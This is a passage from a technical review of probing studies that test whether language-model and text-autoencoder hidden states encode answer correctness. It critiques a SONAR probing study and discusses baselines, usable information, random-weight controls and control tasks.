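In longer chains, text baselines that include position features can score nearly as well as probes. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. Their text baseline uses eleven features, including the position of the final answer, the number of sentences and how often the model backtracks. It predicts whether the final answer is correct with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4-billion model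 and 0.77 for the 8-billion model, compared with 0.81 for the probe on both.

The probe's lead is statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 margin that Subhnil and colleagues set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, so the hidden states contain some information that these eleven features lack.

Probes did worse at finding where a chain goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues had the model restart from many points in each failed chain to find the first step after which it almost never recovered. These steps tend to come late, so a natural baseline is a rule that guesses a late step from the chain's length alone. On the smaller model, a probe trained to locate the step never beat this rule in ten runs, though an average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings. On the larger model, the only probe they tested did worse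 than the rule every time.

They also compared the failing step with other steps at a similar depth in the same chain. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe still predicted lower correctness at the failing step. They found no difference in the smaller model, where they had about a tenth as many examples.

Another way to control position is to read every chain at the same point. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) predicts success from the hidden state at the first step with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for TF-IDF features of that step's text. Position can't explain this gap, but question difficulty may explain part of it, because the hidden state also contains information about the question, which the text classifier doesn't receive. The probe's 95% interval is also wide, from 0.634 to 0.840.

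Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the position problem most directly in *ROM*. They train a detector to stop a model once the model has reached a correct solution. In 273 of their 284 training responses, the first attempt was correct, so a detector could learn to stop after the first attempt whether or not it was right. They therefore added chains with a wrong first attempt followed by a correct one. Another language model planted some of these wrong attempts by rewriting a correct solution to reach a different answer.

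In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues compared the ends of correct and incorrect solutions, which use similar closing phrases. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.87, while a word-based classifier reached 0.54. Within 11 chains that first failed and then succeeded, the probe scored 0.85.

Comparing solutions within a chain controls for the problem and the writing style, but not for order, because the correct solution comes last in all 11 chains. However, a probe that relied on order could score well here only if it had learned that later solutions are better. If most correct solutions in its training data were first attempts, as in the 284 responses, it would more likely have learned the opposite and ranked the solutions in these chains backwards. The score of 0.85 is therefore fairly good evidence of a signal beyond order, though 11 chains are too few to measure its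 size.

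## A text autoencoder that separates valid from invalid text

The models in the earlier studies write answers, so we might expect their hidden states to contain some information about whether an answer is right. A text autoencoder instead encodes a text as a single vector and then decodes the vector into approximately the same text, as *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* explains. If probes could also separate right from wrong in those vectors, learning to copy text might be enough to produce a correctness signal.

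*Investigating Internal Representations of Correctness in SONAR Text Autoencoders* (Nellessen, 2025) tests correctness probes on SONAR, an open model from Meta. The work took about four days at the end of ARENA 5.0, an AI safety research course, and was posted on LessWrong. SONAR's encoder produces a 1,024-dimensional vector for each token and averages these into one vector for the whole text. The decoder writes a text from this vector alone. Logistic regression probes on the averaged vectors separated grammatical from scrambled sentences with 93% accuracy and working from failing Python functions with 96%. The probes were less accurate on sums and chess.

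### Why copying might favour valid text

Nellessen hypothesizes that information about validity helps an autoencoder reconstruct its input. If the text follows known rules, the decoder has fewer possibilities to choose between. For example, ten different words can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so specifying one order takes about 22 bits. If only four of those orders make a sensible sentence, a decoder that has learned the language needs only 2 bits to identify the right one. Scrambled text still needs all 22, so the encoder might represent it differently, and a probe could detect the difference.

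This argument predicts a signal of how likely a text is, not of whether it is correct. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". People often make this mistake, so the sentence is probably more likely than many grammatical sentences with unusual meanings. An efficient code would therefore use fewer bits for it than for those grammatical sentences.

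SONAR may also have little need to save space in its vectors. In *SONAR*, the paper that introduced the model, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) trained one variant to copy its input as well as translate it. The copies scored almost 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, averaged over 200 languages. The researchers conclude that a single vector can store a lot of information and shouldn't be seen as a hard limitation. If a vector has enough room for a scrambled sentence, the encoder gains little by treating a valid one differently.

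Nellessen doesn't report how well SONAR reconstructs valid and invalid texts, so the study doesn't test the hypothesis directly. A companion post from the same project, *investigating representations in the embedding in sonar text*, comes closer. SONAR perfectly reproduced short meaningless sequences, such as the word "dog" among filler symbols, and began to make errors only above about 30 tokens. The post also describes editing the vector for "dog a bit dog b" to replace "bit" with "apple". The decoder instead wrote "dog a likes dog b", which still has a verb in that position.

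The decoder therefore seems to lean towards valid text, as the hypothesis requires. But this tendency could lie entirely in the decoder's weights, which the probes don't read. Duquenne and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own tests, the decoder may restore information that the vector doesn't contain.

### SONAR learned mainly to translate

SONAR can be used as an autoencoder, but reconstruction was a small part of its training. Its encoder and decoder started out as NLLB, a translation model for 200 languages with about a billion parameters. Duquenne and colleagues then trained them further on pairs of translated sentences, with the loss

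L = L_translation + 0.1 · L_alignment + 0.01 · L_denoising

The translation term penalises wrong translations. The alignment term is the mean squared difference between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, so minimising it brings the vectors closer together. For the denoising term, the encoder reads a damaged copy of a sentence and the decoder must produce the original. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) also describes SONAR as initialised from NLLB and trained on translation, autoencoding and alignment.

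Duquenne and colleagues tried a larger role for copying but decided against it. The table shows four of their variants. The first two scores are BLEU, where higher is better. The last column gives the percentage of sentences whose nearest English vector is not that of their translation.

| Training | Translation into English | Copying | Translation not nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 33.2 | 28.6 | 1.3 |
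| Translation and copying, equal weight | 17.6 | 94.6 | 15.9 |
| Translation and 0.1 × denoising | 31.6 | 41.6 | 2.6 |
| SONAR (all three terms) | 32.9 | 32.4 | 1.4 |

Training SONAR to copy its input at full weight almost halved the translation score and moved the languages' embeddings further apart. Even denoising at a weight of 0.1 made translations harder to match, so the weight was reduced to 0.01. Training only the decoder further later raised SONAR's copying score to 41.7. SONAR often paraphrases instead of copying exactly. In the paper's example, "cautioned" becomes "warned" and "early days" becomes "early stages".

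SONAR's representations therefore come from training on more than reconstruction. That training included no correctness labels, so nobody trained SONAR to produce a validity signal. But any such signal could equally come from translation, so Nellessen's conclusion that it emerges naturally from autoencoding doesn't follow. To translate "The dog bit the man", the encoder has to use word order to represent who bit whom.

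The denoising term might even weaken a validity signal. If the encoder alone removed all the damage from a sentence, the damaged sentence and its original would have the same vector, and a probe could not tell them apart. Running the same probes on the variants in the table would show whether the signal gets stronger or weaker as reconstruction gets more weight.

### Five experiments

The table summarises the experiments and adds the cues that an input-only baseline could use. The percentages are accuracies on held-out examples.

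| Valid text | Invalid text or target | Result | Possible surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | The same words, scrambled | 93% | Word pairs, capitals, punctuation |
| Working Python functions | Functions that raise an error | 96% | Tokens such as a division by zero |
| "The result of X + Y is Z" with the true Z | A random number as Z | 76% | The size of Z |
| Random legal chess games | Games with illegal moves | Weak, better with more illegal moves | Moves that are rare at that stage |
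| Random chess games | Features of the final position | No better than the majority class | Game length, captures |

Nellessen reports no input-only baseline for the first three experiments, the ones with clear positive results, but acknowledges that linear probes can find spurious patterns.

### Scrambled sentences

Nellessen first compared grammatical sentences with random text. The two separated clearly, but Nellessen rejected the test because random text isn't the same as ungrammatical text. The improved version pairs each sentence with a scrambled copy of itself. Both have the same words and length, so a classifier that only counts words gets identical features for both and can't do better than chance.

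Word pairs are different, because scrambling breaks them. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) shows this on a similar task, in which a classifier has to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence are swapped. With 100,000 training sentences, accuracy is 50.6% using sentence length, 49.5% using single words, and 63.8% using both single words and word pairs.

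Full scrambling should be much easier to detect. In a ten-word sentence, a swap in the middle breaks three of the nine neighbouring pairs, while a random shuffle breaks about eight on average. A small training set would contain too few repeated pairs for a classifier to learn which are normal. But a simple language model built from word-pair counts in a large amount of ordinary text could score each sentence without access to SONAR, and would be the natural baseline for the 93%.

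Capitals and punctuation could be an even simpler cue. If the shuffle moved each word together with its capital letter or full stop, a rule could accept only texts that start with the capitalised word and end with a full stop. A random shuffle of ten words leaves both the first and last in place once in 90 times, so the rule would be about 99% accurate. Nellessen doesn't specify how the shuffle treated capitals and punctuation. Lower-casing the text and stripping punctuation before scrambling would remove this cue.

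The swapping task also provides some evidence about reconstruction, because Conneau and colleagues trained the same encoders on different objectives. Probes on three types of encoder trained only to reproduce their input classified 62.0% to 71.9% of cases correctly. When these encoders were trained to translate, the probes scored 58.8% to 73.7%. A probe can therefore detect disturbed word order about as well after training on reconstruction alone as after training on translation. But we can't attribute all of this accuracy to either objective, since a probe on one of these encoders with random weights scored 70.6%.

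### Transfer to other languages

Nellessen also tested the English-trained probe on other languages and found that it still separated normal from scrambled sentences. Nellessen interprets this as evidence that SONAR represents universal syntactic patterns. The post doesn't name the languages or give their scores.

A lot of this transfer follows from how Meta trained SONAR. The alignment term explicitly pulls translations together, and for all but 1.4% of sentences the nearest English vector is the right translation. The companion post compared about 300 English sentences with their Spanish translations and found that the vectors differed by a small and nearly constant offset. If we write h for the English vector and d for the offset, the probe's score for the Spanish sentence is

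w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d

The offset adds the same amount, w · d, to every score. It may move some sentences across the decision threshold, but it doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. So if the offset is constant, a linear probe that detects a property in English vectors will also detect it in Spanish vectors, whether the property is grammar, topic or something trivial.

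This explanation is incomplete because Meta aligned ordinary translated sentences, and nothing in SONAR's training directly required a scrambled Spanish sentence to lie near its scrambled English counterpart. The transfer therefore suggests that scrambling moves the vectors of different languages in a similar direction, though we can't tell from this what the direction represents.

The transfer rules out the possibility that the probe only memorised which English word pairs are normal, since nearly all the pairs in another language are new. But SONAR's encoder has processed text in 200 languages, so it could have learned which word orders are common in each. If it represents unusual text similarly across languages, a probe trained on English would transfer well by detecting improbable text rather than violations of grammar.

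The punctuation cue could also transfer between languages. English, Spanish and French all start sentences with a capital letter and end them with a full stop, so misplaced capitals and full stops would give the encoder much the same input in all three. Chinese and Hindi would be a better test because they have no capital letters.

To separate grammar from improbability, we need ungrammatical sentences made of ordinary word pairs. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is one, because "cabinets are" is a normal pair. If a probe trained on scrambled sentences detects grammatical errors in general, it should reject this sentence and accept sentences that are strange but grammatical.

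Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on language models, which learn to predict the next token rather than reconstruct sentences. They trained probes on 50,000 English sentences and copies in which they had inserted, deleted or locally shuffled words, and tested the probes on benchmarks of specific grammatical errors. On the English benchmarks, the probes identified the grammatical sentence more accurately than the model's own sentence probabilities did. When both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, the probes did worse than the probabilities, as we would hope for a detector of grammar.

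The English-trained probes also transferred to six other languages, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.83, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for probability. For Dutch, where Wang and colleagues could compare grammatical sentences with minimally altered ones, probability ranked the pairs correctly more often than the probe did in all four models. Probes can therefore transfer between languages without an alignment term, but the transfer is weaker for real grammatical errors than a test with scrambled text might suggest.

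Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, controlled for differences in wording by reading the hidden state at the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical and at the word before it. At the earlier word, the grammatical and ungrammatical versions may already differ in wording, but neither contains an error yet. Probes there scored within 3 percentage points of probes trained on shuffled labels, so these earlier differences did not reveal the label. Li and Kim also trained probes on one type of error and tested them on others, and found broad transfer between error types and partial transfer between languages.

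These results make it more plausible that SONAR also represents grammaticality to some extent. But the models have different training objectives, and the SONAR study doesn't compare its probe with text probability or test it on specific errors. Its result is best described as a direction that separates normal from scrambled text in several languages.

### Working and failing Python functions

The code experiment has the highest accuracy and probably the most obvious cue. Nellessen gave all the functions similar names, so the name couldn't reveal the label. The working functions did things like print "Hello World" or add an entry to a dictionary, while the failing ones contained errors such as division by zero or invalid syntax. If "/ 0" appears only in failing functions and "print" mostly in working ones, a classifier that counts tokens could match the probe's 96% without any representation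 of how code runs.

The PCA plots, which don't depend on the labels, fit this explanation. The two classes separated clearly for random text and for code, where the vocabulary probably differed between classes, but not for scrambled sentences, where the vocabulary was the same. A large visible separation may therefore reflect differences in vocabulary rather than validity.

Nellessen suggests that the probe did well on code because valid code is easier to compress and because code was common in SONAR's training data. The second reason is doubtful. Duquenne and colleagues trained SONAR on the data used for NLLB, which consists of translated sentence pairs produced by people, generated by machine or mined from existing text. These may include fragments of code, but Python functions are unlikely to be common. The encoder was probably trained on less code than text in any human language, yet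 the probe did best on code.

Compression doesn't obviously distinguish these functions either. The expressions "10 / 0" and "10 / 2" both follow Python's grammar and are the same length, and "10 / 0" fails only when the program runs.

A better dataset would use the same tokens in both classes. For example, "x = 0 / 10" runs but "x = 10 / 0" fails, and a function that creates a dictionary d and then adds an entry to it fails if we swap the two lines. Token counts can't distinguish the working versions from the failing ones. Pairs of adjacent tokens still can in the first example, because "/ 0" occurs only in the failing version, so the dataset should also include working functions in which "/ 0" appears inside a printed string.

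### True and false sums

For arithmetic, Nellessen used sentences of the form "The result of X + Y is Z", where Z was either the true sum or a random number. The probe's accuracy was 80% on the training data and 76% on the test data. The post describes this as limited mathematical understanding that probably reflects patterns in SONAR's training data. But random numbers and true sums usually have different distributions, so the size of Z alone may reveal the label.

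How much it reveals depends on how the experimenter draws the numbers, which the post doesn't specify. As an illustration, suppose X and Y are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 equally likely pairs, and the probability that their sum is s is

P(s | true) = (100 − |s − 99|) / 10,000

for s from 0 to 198. Sums near 99 are the most common because many pairs produce them, while only 0 + 0 gives 0. If half of the statements are true, the best classifier that sees only Z chooses whichever label makes that Z more likely, and its accuracy is

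½ · Σ max( P(s | true), P(s | wrong) )

where the sum runs over all possible results s. We can ignore the rare cases in which a random number happens to be the true sum.

If wrong results are uniform from 0 to 198, each has a probability of 1/199. Each value from 50 to 148 is more likely than this as a true sum, so the classifier should accept results in that range and reject all others. The range contains 74.5% of true sums and 49.7% of wrong results, so the accuracy is ½ · (0.745 + 0.503), or 62%. The table shows the same calculation for other choices.

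| Wrong results | Accept Z if it is | True sums accepted | Wrong sums accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 99 | 100 or more | 49.5% | 0% | 75% |
| Uniform, 0 to 198 | 50 to 148 | 74.5% | 49.7% | 62% |
| Uniform, 0 to 358 | 27 to 171 | 92.4% | 40.4% | 76% |
| Uniform, 0 to 999 | 10 to 188 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 90% |
| True sums of other items | Any rule | Same as wrong | Same as true | 50% |

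An answer-only baseline could therefore score anywhere from chance to well above the probe's 76%.

Drawing the wrong results from 0 to 99 would be a natural choice for someone using the same random-number function for X, Y and Z. It would also fit Nellessen's plots, where the scores of true sums form two clusters, one of which the probe tends to classify as wrong. Half of the true sums would be 100 or more, above any wrong result, and the other half would fall in the same range as the wrong results. This is only a guess, but it reproduces both the accuracy and the two clusters without any arithmetic.

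The results for other operations fit less well. Nellessen reports below-chance accuracy for multiplication and subtraction. If wrong products were uniform from 0 to 9,801, the largest possible product, accepting results below about 3,600 would be 68% accurate, because most correct products are small. A probe that can detect the size of a sum should be able to use this cue too. Either the wrong answers for multiplication had a different distribution, or the probe on sums used something other than size.

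Accuracy below chance is a reason to check the setup. A probe without useful information should be right about half the time, apart from random variation. It can do worse if a true statement is in the training data and a false statement with the same X and Y is in the test data. A probe that memorised X and Y from the true statement will then label the false one as true. Putting both statements on the same side of the train/test split would prevent this.

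The experiment's code would resolve much of the uncertainty about sums, because the line that generates the random number would show which calculation applies. The companion post links to scripts for working with SONAR, which may include this experiment.

### What swapped sums leave in place

We can remove the answer-only cue by swapping true results between statements. Swapping the results of "12 + 15 is 27" and "80 + 61 is 141" gives the false statements "12 + 15 is 141" and "80 + 61 is 27". Across the original and swapped statements, every result occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one, so the result alone can't predict the label.

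But the false statements in this example are absurdly wrong, so a classifier that reads the whole sentence can reject them without computing the exact sum. Like the paired code words in the rigged inference dataset, this absurdity appears only when the parts are combined, so no partial-input baseline can detect it.

Suppose X and Y are again uniform from 0 to 99, and a classifier can tell only whether each is below 50. If both are below 50, their sum is at most 98 and usually near 49. The best rule then accepts results up to 78. It accepts 92% of the true sums and 32% of the swapped ones, so it is 80% accurate. If both numbers are 50 or more, the best rule accepts high results instead and is also 80% accurate. If only one is below 50, the best rule is 67% accurate. Over all cases, the classifier is 73% accurate, almost matching the SONAR probe.

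A probe could score much higher on swapped sums by using only the tens digits of X and Y to make a rough estimate. If X is in the thirties and Y in the forties, for example, the sum must be between 70 and 88. A rule that rejects every result outside the possible range would accept all of the true sums and 13% of the swapped ones, for an accuracy of 94%.

We could distinguish estimation from exact addition by grouping the false statements by how far Z is from the true sum. A probe that relies on rough size should fall towards chance accuracy as the errors get smaller. If a probe were equally accurate for errors of 1 and 100, rough size couldn't explain its performance. Swapping results only between statements with similar sums would give the test enough small errors while keeping Z itself uninformative.

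### Legal and illegal chess games

For chess, Nellessen generated random games in PGN, the standard notation for listing moves, and put illegal moves in some of them. The probe separated legal from illegal games only weakly, and did better when there were more illegal moves. Nellessen concludes that SONAR is somewhat sensitive to the rules but has no robust understanding of them.

Nellessen chose random games because hardly any would have appeared in SONAR's training data, so the encoder couldn't rely on memorised common move sequences. The probe could still learn surface cues from its labelled examples. White has only 20 legal first moves, all with pawns or knights, so a game that starts with a queen move must be illegal. If the illegal moves were drawn from a wider set than the legal ones, a classifier that counts which moves occur at each move number could detect many illegal moves without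 tracking the position.

The improvement with more illegal moves doesn't distinguish such a cue from knowledge of the rules. Suppose that each illegal move shifts the probe's score by the same small amount and that the scores otherwise vary normally. If one illegal move allows 55% accuracy, four would allow 69% and eight would allow 84%. Accuracy would rise this way whether the shift came from the move's illegality or just its unusual wording.

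In the last experiment, Nellessen trained probes to predict features of the position after a series of moves, such as whether White still had a queen and which side had more pieces. None was more accurate than always predicting the majority class. Nellessen takes this to mean that the model has no internal representation of the board.

Accuracy can hide a weak signal. If White still has a queen in 90% of the games, a probe might correctly identify some games in which the chance of having lost it is 40%. Even in those games the queen is more likely to be on the board than not, so the probe's best guess would be "queen on the board" every time. Its accuracy would then equal the majority baseline even though its AUROC was above 0.5.

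SONAR may also have failed to store the moves. In the companion post, reconstruction of meaningless sequences began to deteriorate above about 30 tokens, and a game with 20 moves by each side has more tokens than that. Decoding the vectors back into text would show whether the moves survived. If they didn't, the probes' failure reflects the limits of the vector for long, unfamiliar sequences, and is little evidence about whether an autoencoder that could reproduce the games would represent the board.

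## What counts as an emergent correctness signal

Nellessen concludes that a validity signal emerges naturally from autoencoding. This conclusion combines four claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own control.

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode correctness from the representation | A held-out score above chance, on data where surface cues don't predict the label |
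| Correctness is easier to decode there than from the text | A gain over a text baseline that uses the same kind of classifier |
| Training made it easier | A gain over the same network with random weights |
| Training did so without correctness labels | The same gain in a model that nobody trained on such labels |

The fourth claim is hard to check for chat models, because developers often train them further on graded answers. Kazei, for example, suggests that Llama's training taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. That training would have required graded answers, so a correctness signal in Llama may come from the grades. Running the same probe on the base model, which has not had this further training, would help show whether the signal was already there. But even a base model's training text includes exam keys, corrected homework and forum replies that point out bugs,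 so it is only relatively free of correctness labels.

### Why a hidden state cannot add information

Write X for the input text, Y for the correctness label and φ(X) for the hidden state that the network computes from the text. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality states that, for any function φ,

I(φ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

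Anyone who has the text can compute the hidden state from it, so the text contains at least as much information about the label as the hidden state does.

This also holds for factual statements. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" contains no evidence that it is true, while the network's weights store some geography. But the weights are the same for every sentence, so they are part of the function φ. Because each sentence is either true or false, the text already determines the label. The network only makes the label easier to extract, as decryption makes a message readable.

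In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) apply the inequality to BERT. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, we could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. The inequality then holds in both directions, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. They argue that researchers should instead study ease of extraction, though they don't define it.

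Their experiments compared how well BERT's vectors and those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, predict parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information, because they also identify the word. But the estimated gain from BERT over fastText was negative in six of the languages, because the probes had to learn from limited data and so fell short of perfect ones. A small negative gain for a correctness probe can have the same cause.

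### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made ease of extraction precise by restricting the classifier. First choose a family V of classifiers, such as all logistic regressions. The uncertainty about Y that remains given X is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

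Here f(Y | X) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. A probability of ½ costs 1 bit and a probability of 1 costs nothing. The usable information in X is the amount by which X lowers the loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the input can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted text, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text but is useless to an ordinary language classifier. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing only makes existing information more usable, so the data-processing inequality still holds. This is more accurate than Xu and colleagues' description of the increase as a violation of the inequality.

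The conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues extends this definition to a baseline with features B:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

This is the best loss with the baseline features, minus the best loss with those features plus the representation.

Suppose a dataset has pairs of questions that share two possible answers. For example, one pair asks for the capital of Australia and for the city with the famous Opera House, and the answers are Canberra and Sydney. In each pair, let a be 1 for the first question and 0 for the second, and let b be 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. An answer is correct exactly when a = b. If all four combinations are equally common, the best logistic regression on a and b gives every item a probability of ½, for a log loss of 1 bit per item.

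Now suppose the hidden state also contains a number m that matches the correctness label for 90% of the items, with its errors spread evenly over the four combinations. A logistic regression on a, b and m gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever label m indicates. Its average loss is

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

The hidden state therefore adds 0.531 bits of usable information. But a and b already determine the label, which equals 1 − a − b + 2ab, so m adds no mutual information at all. If the classifier can also use the product ab, the text features are sufficient and the gain disappears:

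| Classifier family | Loss with a and b | Loss with a, b and m | Usable information from m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression with the product ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gain therefore depends on the choice of classifier. A peer model's hidden states are a demanding baseline because the peer has already computed many such products.

The gain also depends on what the baseline leaves out. Length carries much less information than the full text, so the hidden state can easily contain information that a length baseline lacks. In the invented set of 1,000 answers introduced at the beginning, length alone leaves a loss of 0.533 bits per answer. Adding the probe that flags 50 of the 60 short wrong answers lowers the loss to 0.313 bits. This gain of 0.220 bits could come entirely from one telltale word in those 50 answers. It shows that correctness is easier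 to predict from the hidden state than from length, but the second claim requires more than that.

Conditioning can also change how layers compare. Hewitt and colleagues probed ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors, for parts of speech. When they subtracted the word vectors' score, the first layer had 0.20 bits and the second had 0.16. When they conditioned on the word vectors instead, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent deficit was in information the word vectors already supplied. Similarly, a correctness probe that gets worse in late layers may be losing access only to length or topic.

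### What a network with random weights can do

A probe's gain over the text baseline doesn't show that training produced the signal. In the example above, a unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs the product ab. A wide enough untrained layer of similar units, with random weights, would let a logistic regression label every item correctly.

Random layers also preserve much of what was already easy to decode. If a layer multiplies a vector x by an invertible matrix W, any linear probe on x with weights w has an exact equivalent on Wx with weights (W⁻¹)ᵀw.

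The untrained-encoder control runs the same probe, with the same data splits, on the same architecture with random weights. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) included a version of this control. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. Those word vectors were already trained, so the 0.3-point difference measures only the effect of training the layers above them.

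Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested one control that kept the trained word vectors and others that randomised everything. They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of several Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model then described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which tokens activate the feature.

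For the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores fell to about chance when the same token got a different random vector each time it appeared, so the metric wasn't simply broken. Random networks keep a token's identity, so an autoencoder can find a feature that means "this token is 'dog'", which is easy to describe. Trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens activated each feature. It was usually one or a few in random networks, while in trained networks features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

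Heap and colleagues' result concerns one family of metrics and doesn't involve correctness. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find no learned structure in trained models, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones. But even an accurate, readable description of a "correct code" feature would not show that training produced the feature.

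An untrained network can also beat every trained one. In *Shared Is Not Enough*, Kakati (2026) trained small encoders on simulated images and probed them for the shape of the patterns in each image. The score is the reduction in median error compared with always guessing the median, and a score of 0.1 means the probe removes about 15% of the error. I-JEPA trains an encoder by predicting the encoded form of hidden image regions from the visible ones. Its median score was about 40% of that of SimCLR, which learns to match two views of the same scene. With a wider prediction network, I-JEPA scored higher than SimCLR for every random seed.

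The median score of an untrained encoder was 0.310, higher than that of any trained encoder, including one trained to reconstruct hidden pixels. The differences between the trained encoders' scores therefore don't show that the wider network taught the encoder to represent shape. Every training method made shape harder for this probe to decode, by different amounts. Kakati can't tell whether training removed the information or just made it less accessible. The encoders were small and the images artificial, so we shouldn't expect the same result for correctness in text. But the result does show that a difference between two trained encoders can't support the third claim.

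An untrained encoder doesn't replace a text baseline. Its hidden states also contain length and vocabulary, so it can benefit from label leakage. Training may make those cues easier to decode, in which case the trained encoder would beat the untrained one because it represents length better.

### Control tasks

An untrained encoder tests what the representation owes to training. A control task tests how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang built theirs by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be an adverb. No linguistic knowledge helps with this task, so a probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. They define

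selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words.

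Selectivity also helped distinguish ELMo's second layer from an untrained network with nearly the same accuracy. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 65.2% for the trained layer and 75.7% for the untrained network. Word identity was harder to decode from the trained layer, so a probe that reached similar accuracy there must have relied more on other information.

These numbers also show that the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found an effect in the other direction, with control scores falling substantially on a random model. Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity itself. A lookup table would do best on the control task, so selectivity penalises memorisation, and they see no reason to do that because learning a language involves a lot of memorisation.

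Control tasks need some adjustment for correctness probes. Hewitt and Liang's version works because the same words occur in the training and test sets. If each question appears in only one set, learning the random labels of the training questions doesn't help a probe predict those of the test questions, and even a very flexible probe will score about 0.5. The experimenter could instead assign the random labels to something that appears in both sets, such as the question templates in ConfabQA. A high control score would then show that a probe can recognise the template, and that its accuracy on the real task might come from learning which templates are hard.

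High selectivity doesn't rule out a surface cue, because a probe that tracks only length also fails on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates the evidence when it describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

### Following a signal through training

Another way to test whether training produced a signal is to measure it repeatedly during training. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) does this for ten checkpoints of two Pythia models. For each position in a Wikipedia text, the label records whether the model's loss on the next token was higher than its confidence and the size of its hidden state would predict, rather than whether a statement is true.

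Carmichael trained a linear probe on a middle layer to predict this label, then measured the rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss, again controlling for confidence and hidden-state size. In GPT-2, these controls lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed 60% of it on average. Most of the probes' signal was therefore available from the model's output. A stricter score also controls for the predictions of a small network trained to predict the loss from the model's last layer.

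| Training step | 1B model, main score | 1B model, stricter score | 1.4B model, main score | 1.4B model, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.079 | 0.297 | 0.065 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.003 |

Both models' main scores dropped below 0.15 around step 16,000. The smaller model's score recovered, but the larger model's recovered only briefly. The larger model still ended up better at predicting text, so this kind of signal doesn't necessarily get stronger as a model improves.

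Carmichael attributes the loss to architecture, because the two Pythia sizes with the lowest final scores both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads. A permutation test of the gap between these two sizes and the other six gives p = 0.036, but the two lowest scores always produce the largest gap. A more relevant figure is the probability that the two lowest sizes would have the same layer and head counts by chance. This is 7%, because two of the 28 possible pairs match (the 2.8B and 6.9B models also share their counts). A third model with 24 layers and 16 heads also scored low, but it had the same architecture as the 1.4B model and was trained on a deduplicated version of the same text collection.

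The checkpoints don't show that training created the signal. The first one comes after about half a billion tokens, when both main scores were already higher than at the end of training. Carmichael also reports near-zero scores for "random untrained probes", but those are probes with random weights applied to a trained language model. Pythia's weights at step 0 are public, and Heap and colleagues used them, so someone could compare the trained model with an untrained one.

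This signal wouldn't support the fourth claim either. The label depends on how well the model predicted the actual next token. The model was trained to predict that token, so the training data supplied an answer at every position.

A signal can also become stronger during training without being useful to the model. In 2026, one experimenter tested the idea that a small transformer's hidden states represent a feature only if predicting the next token requires it. The experimenter published two predictions before training the models, and both failed. The first concerned models trained on paths through mazes. The next step depends on the current position and the goal, so the experimenter predicted that probes for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. Their accuracy was 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one,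 a gap of 0.15.

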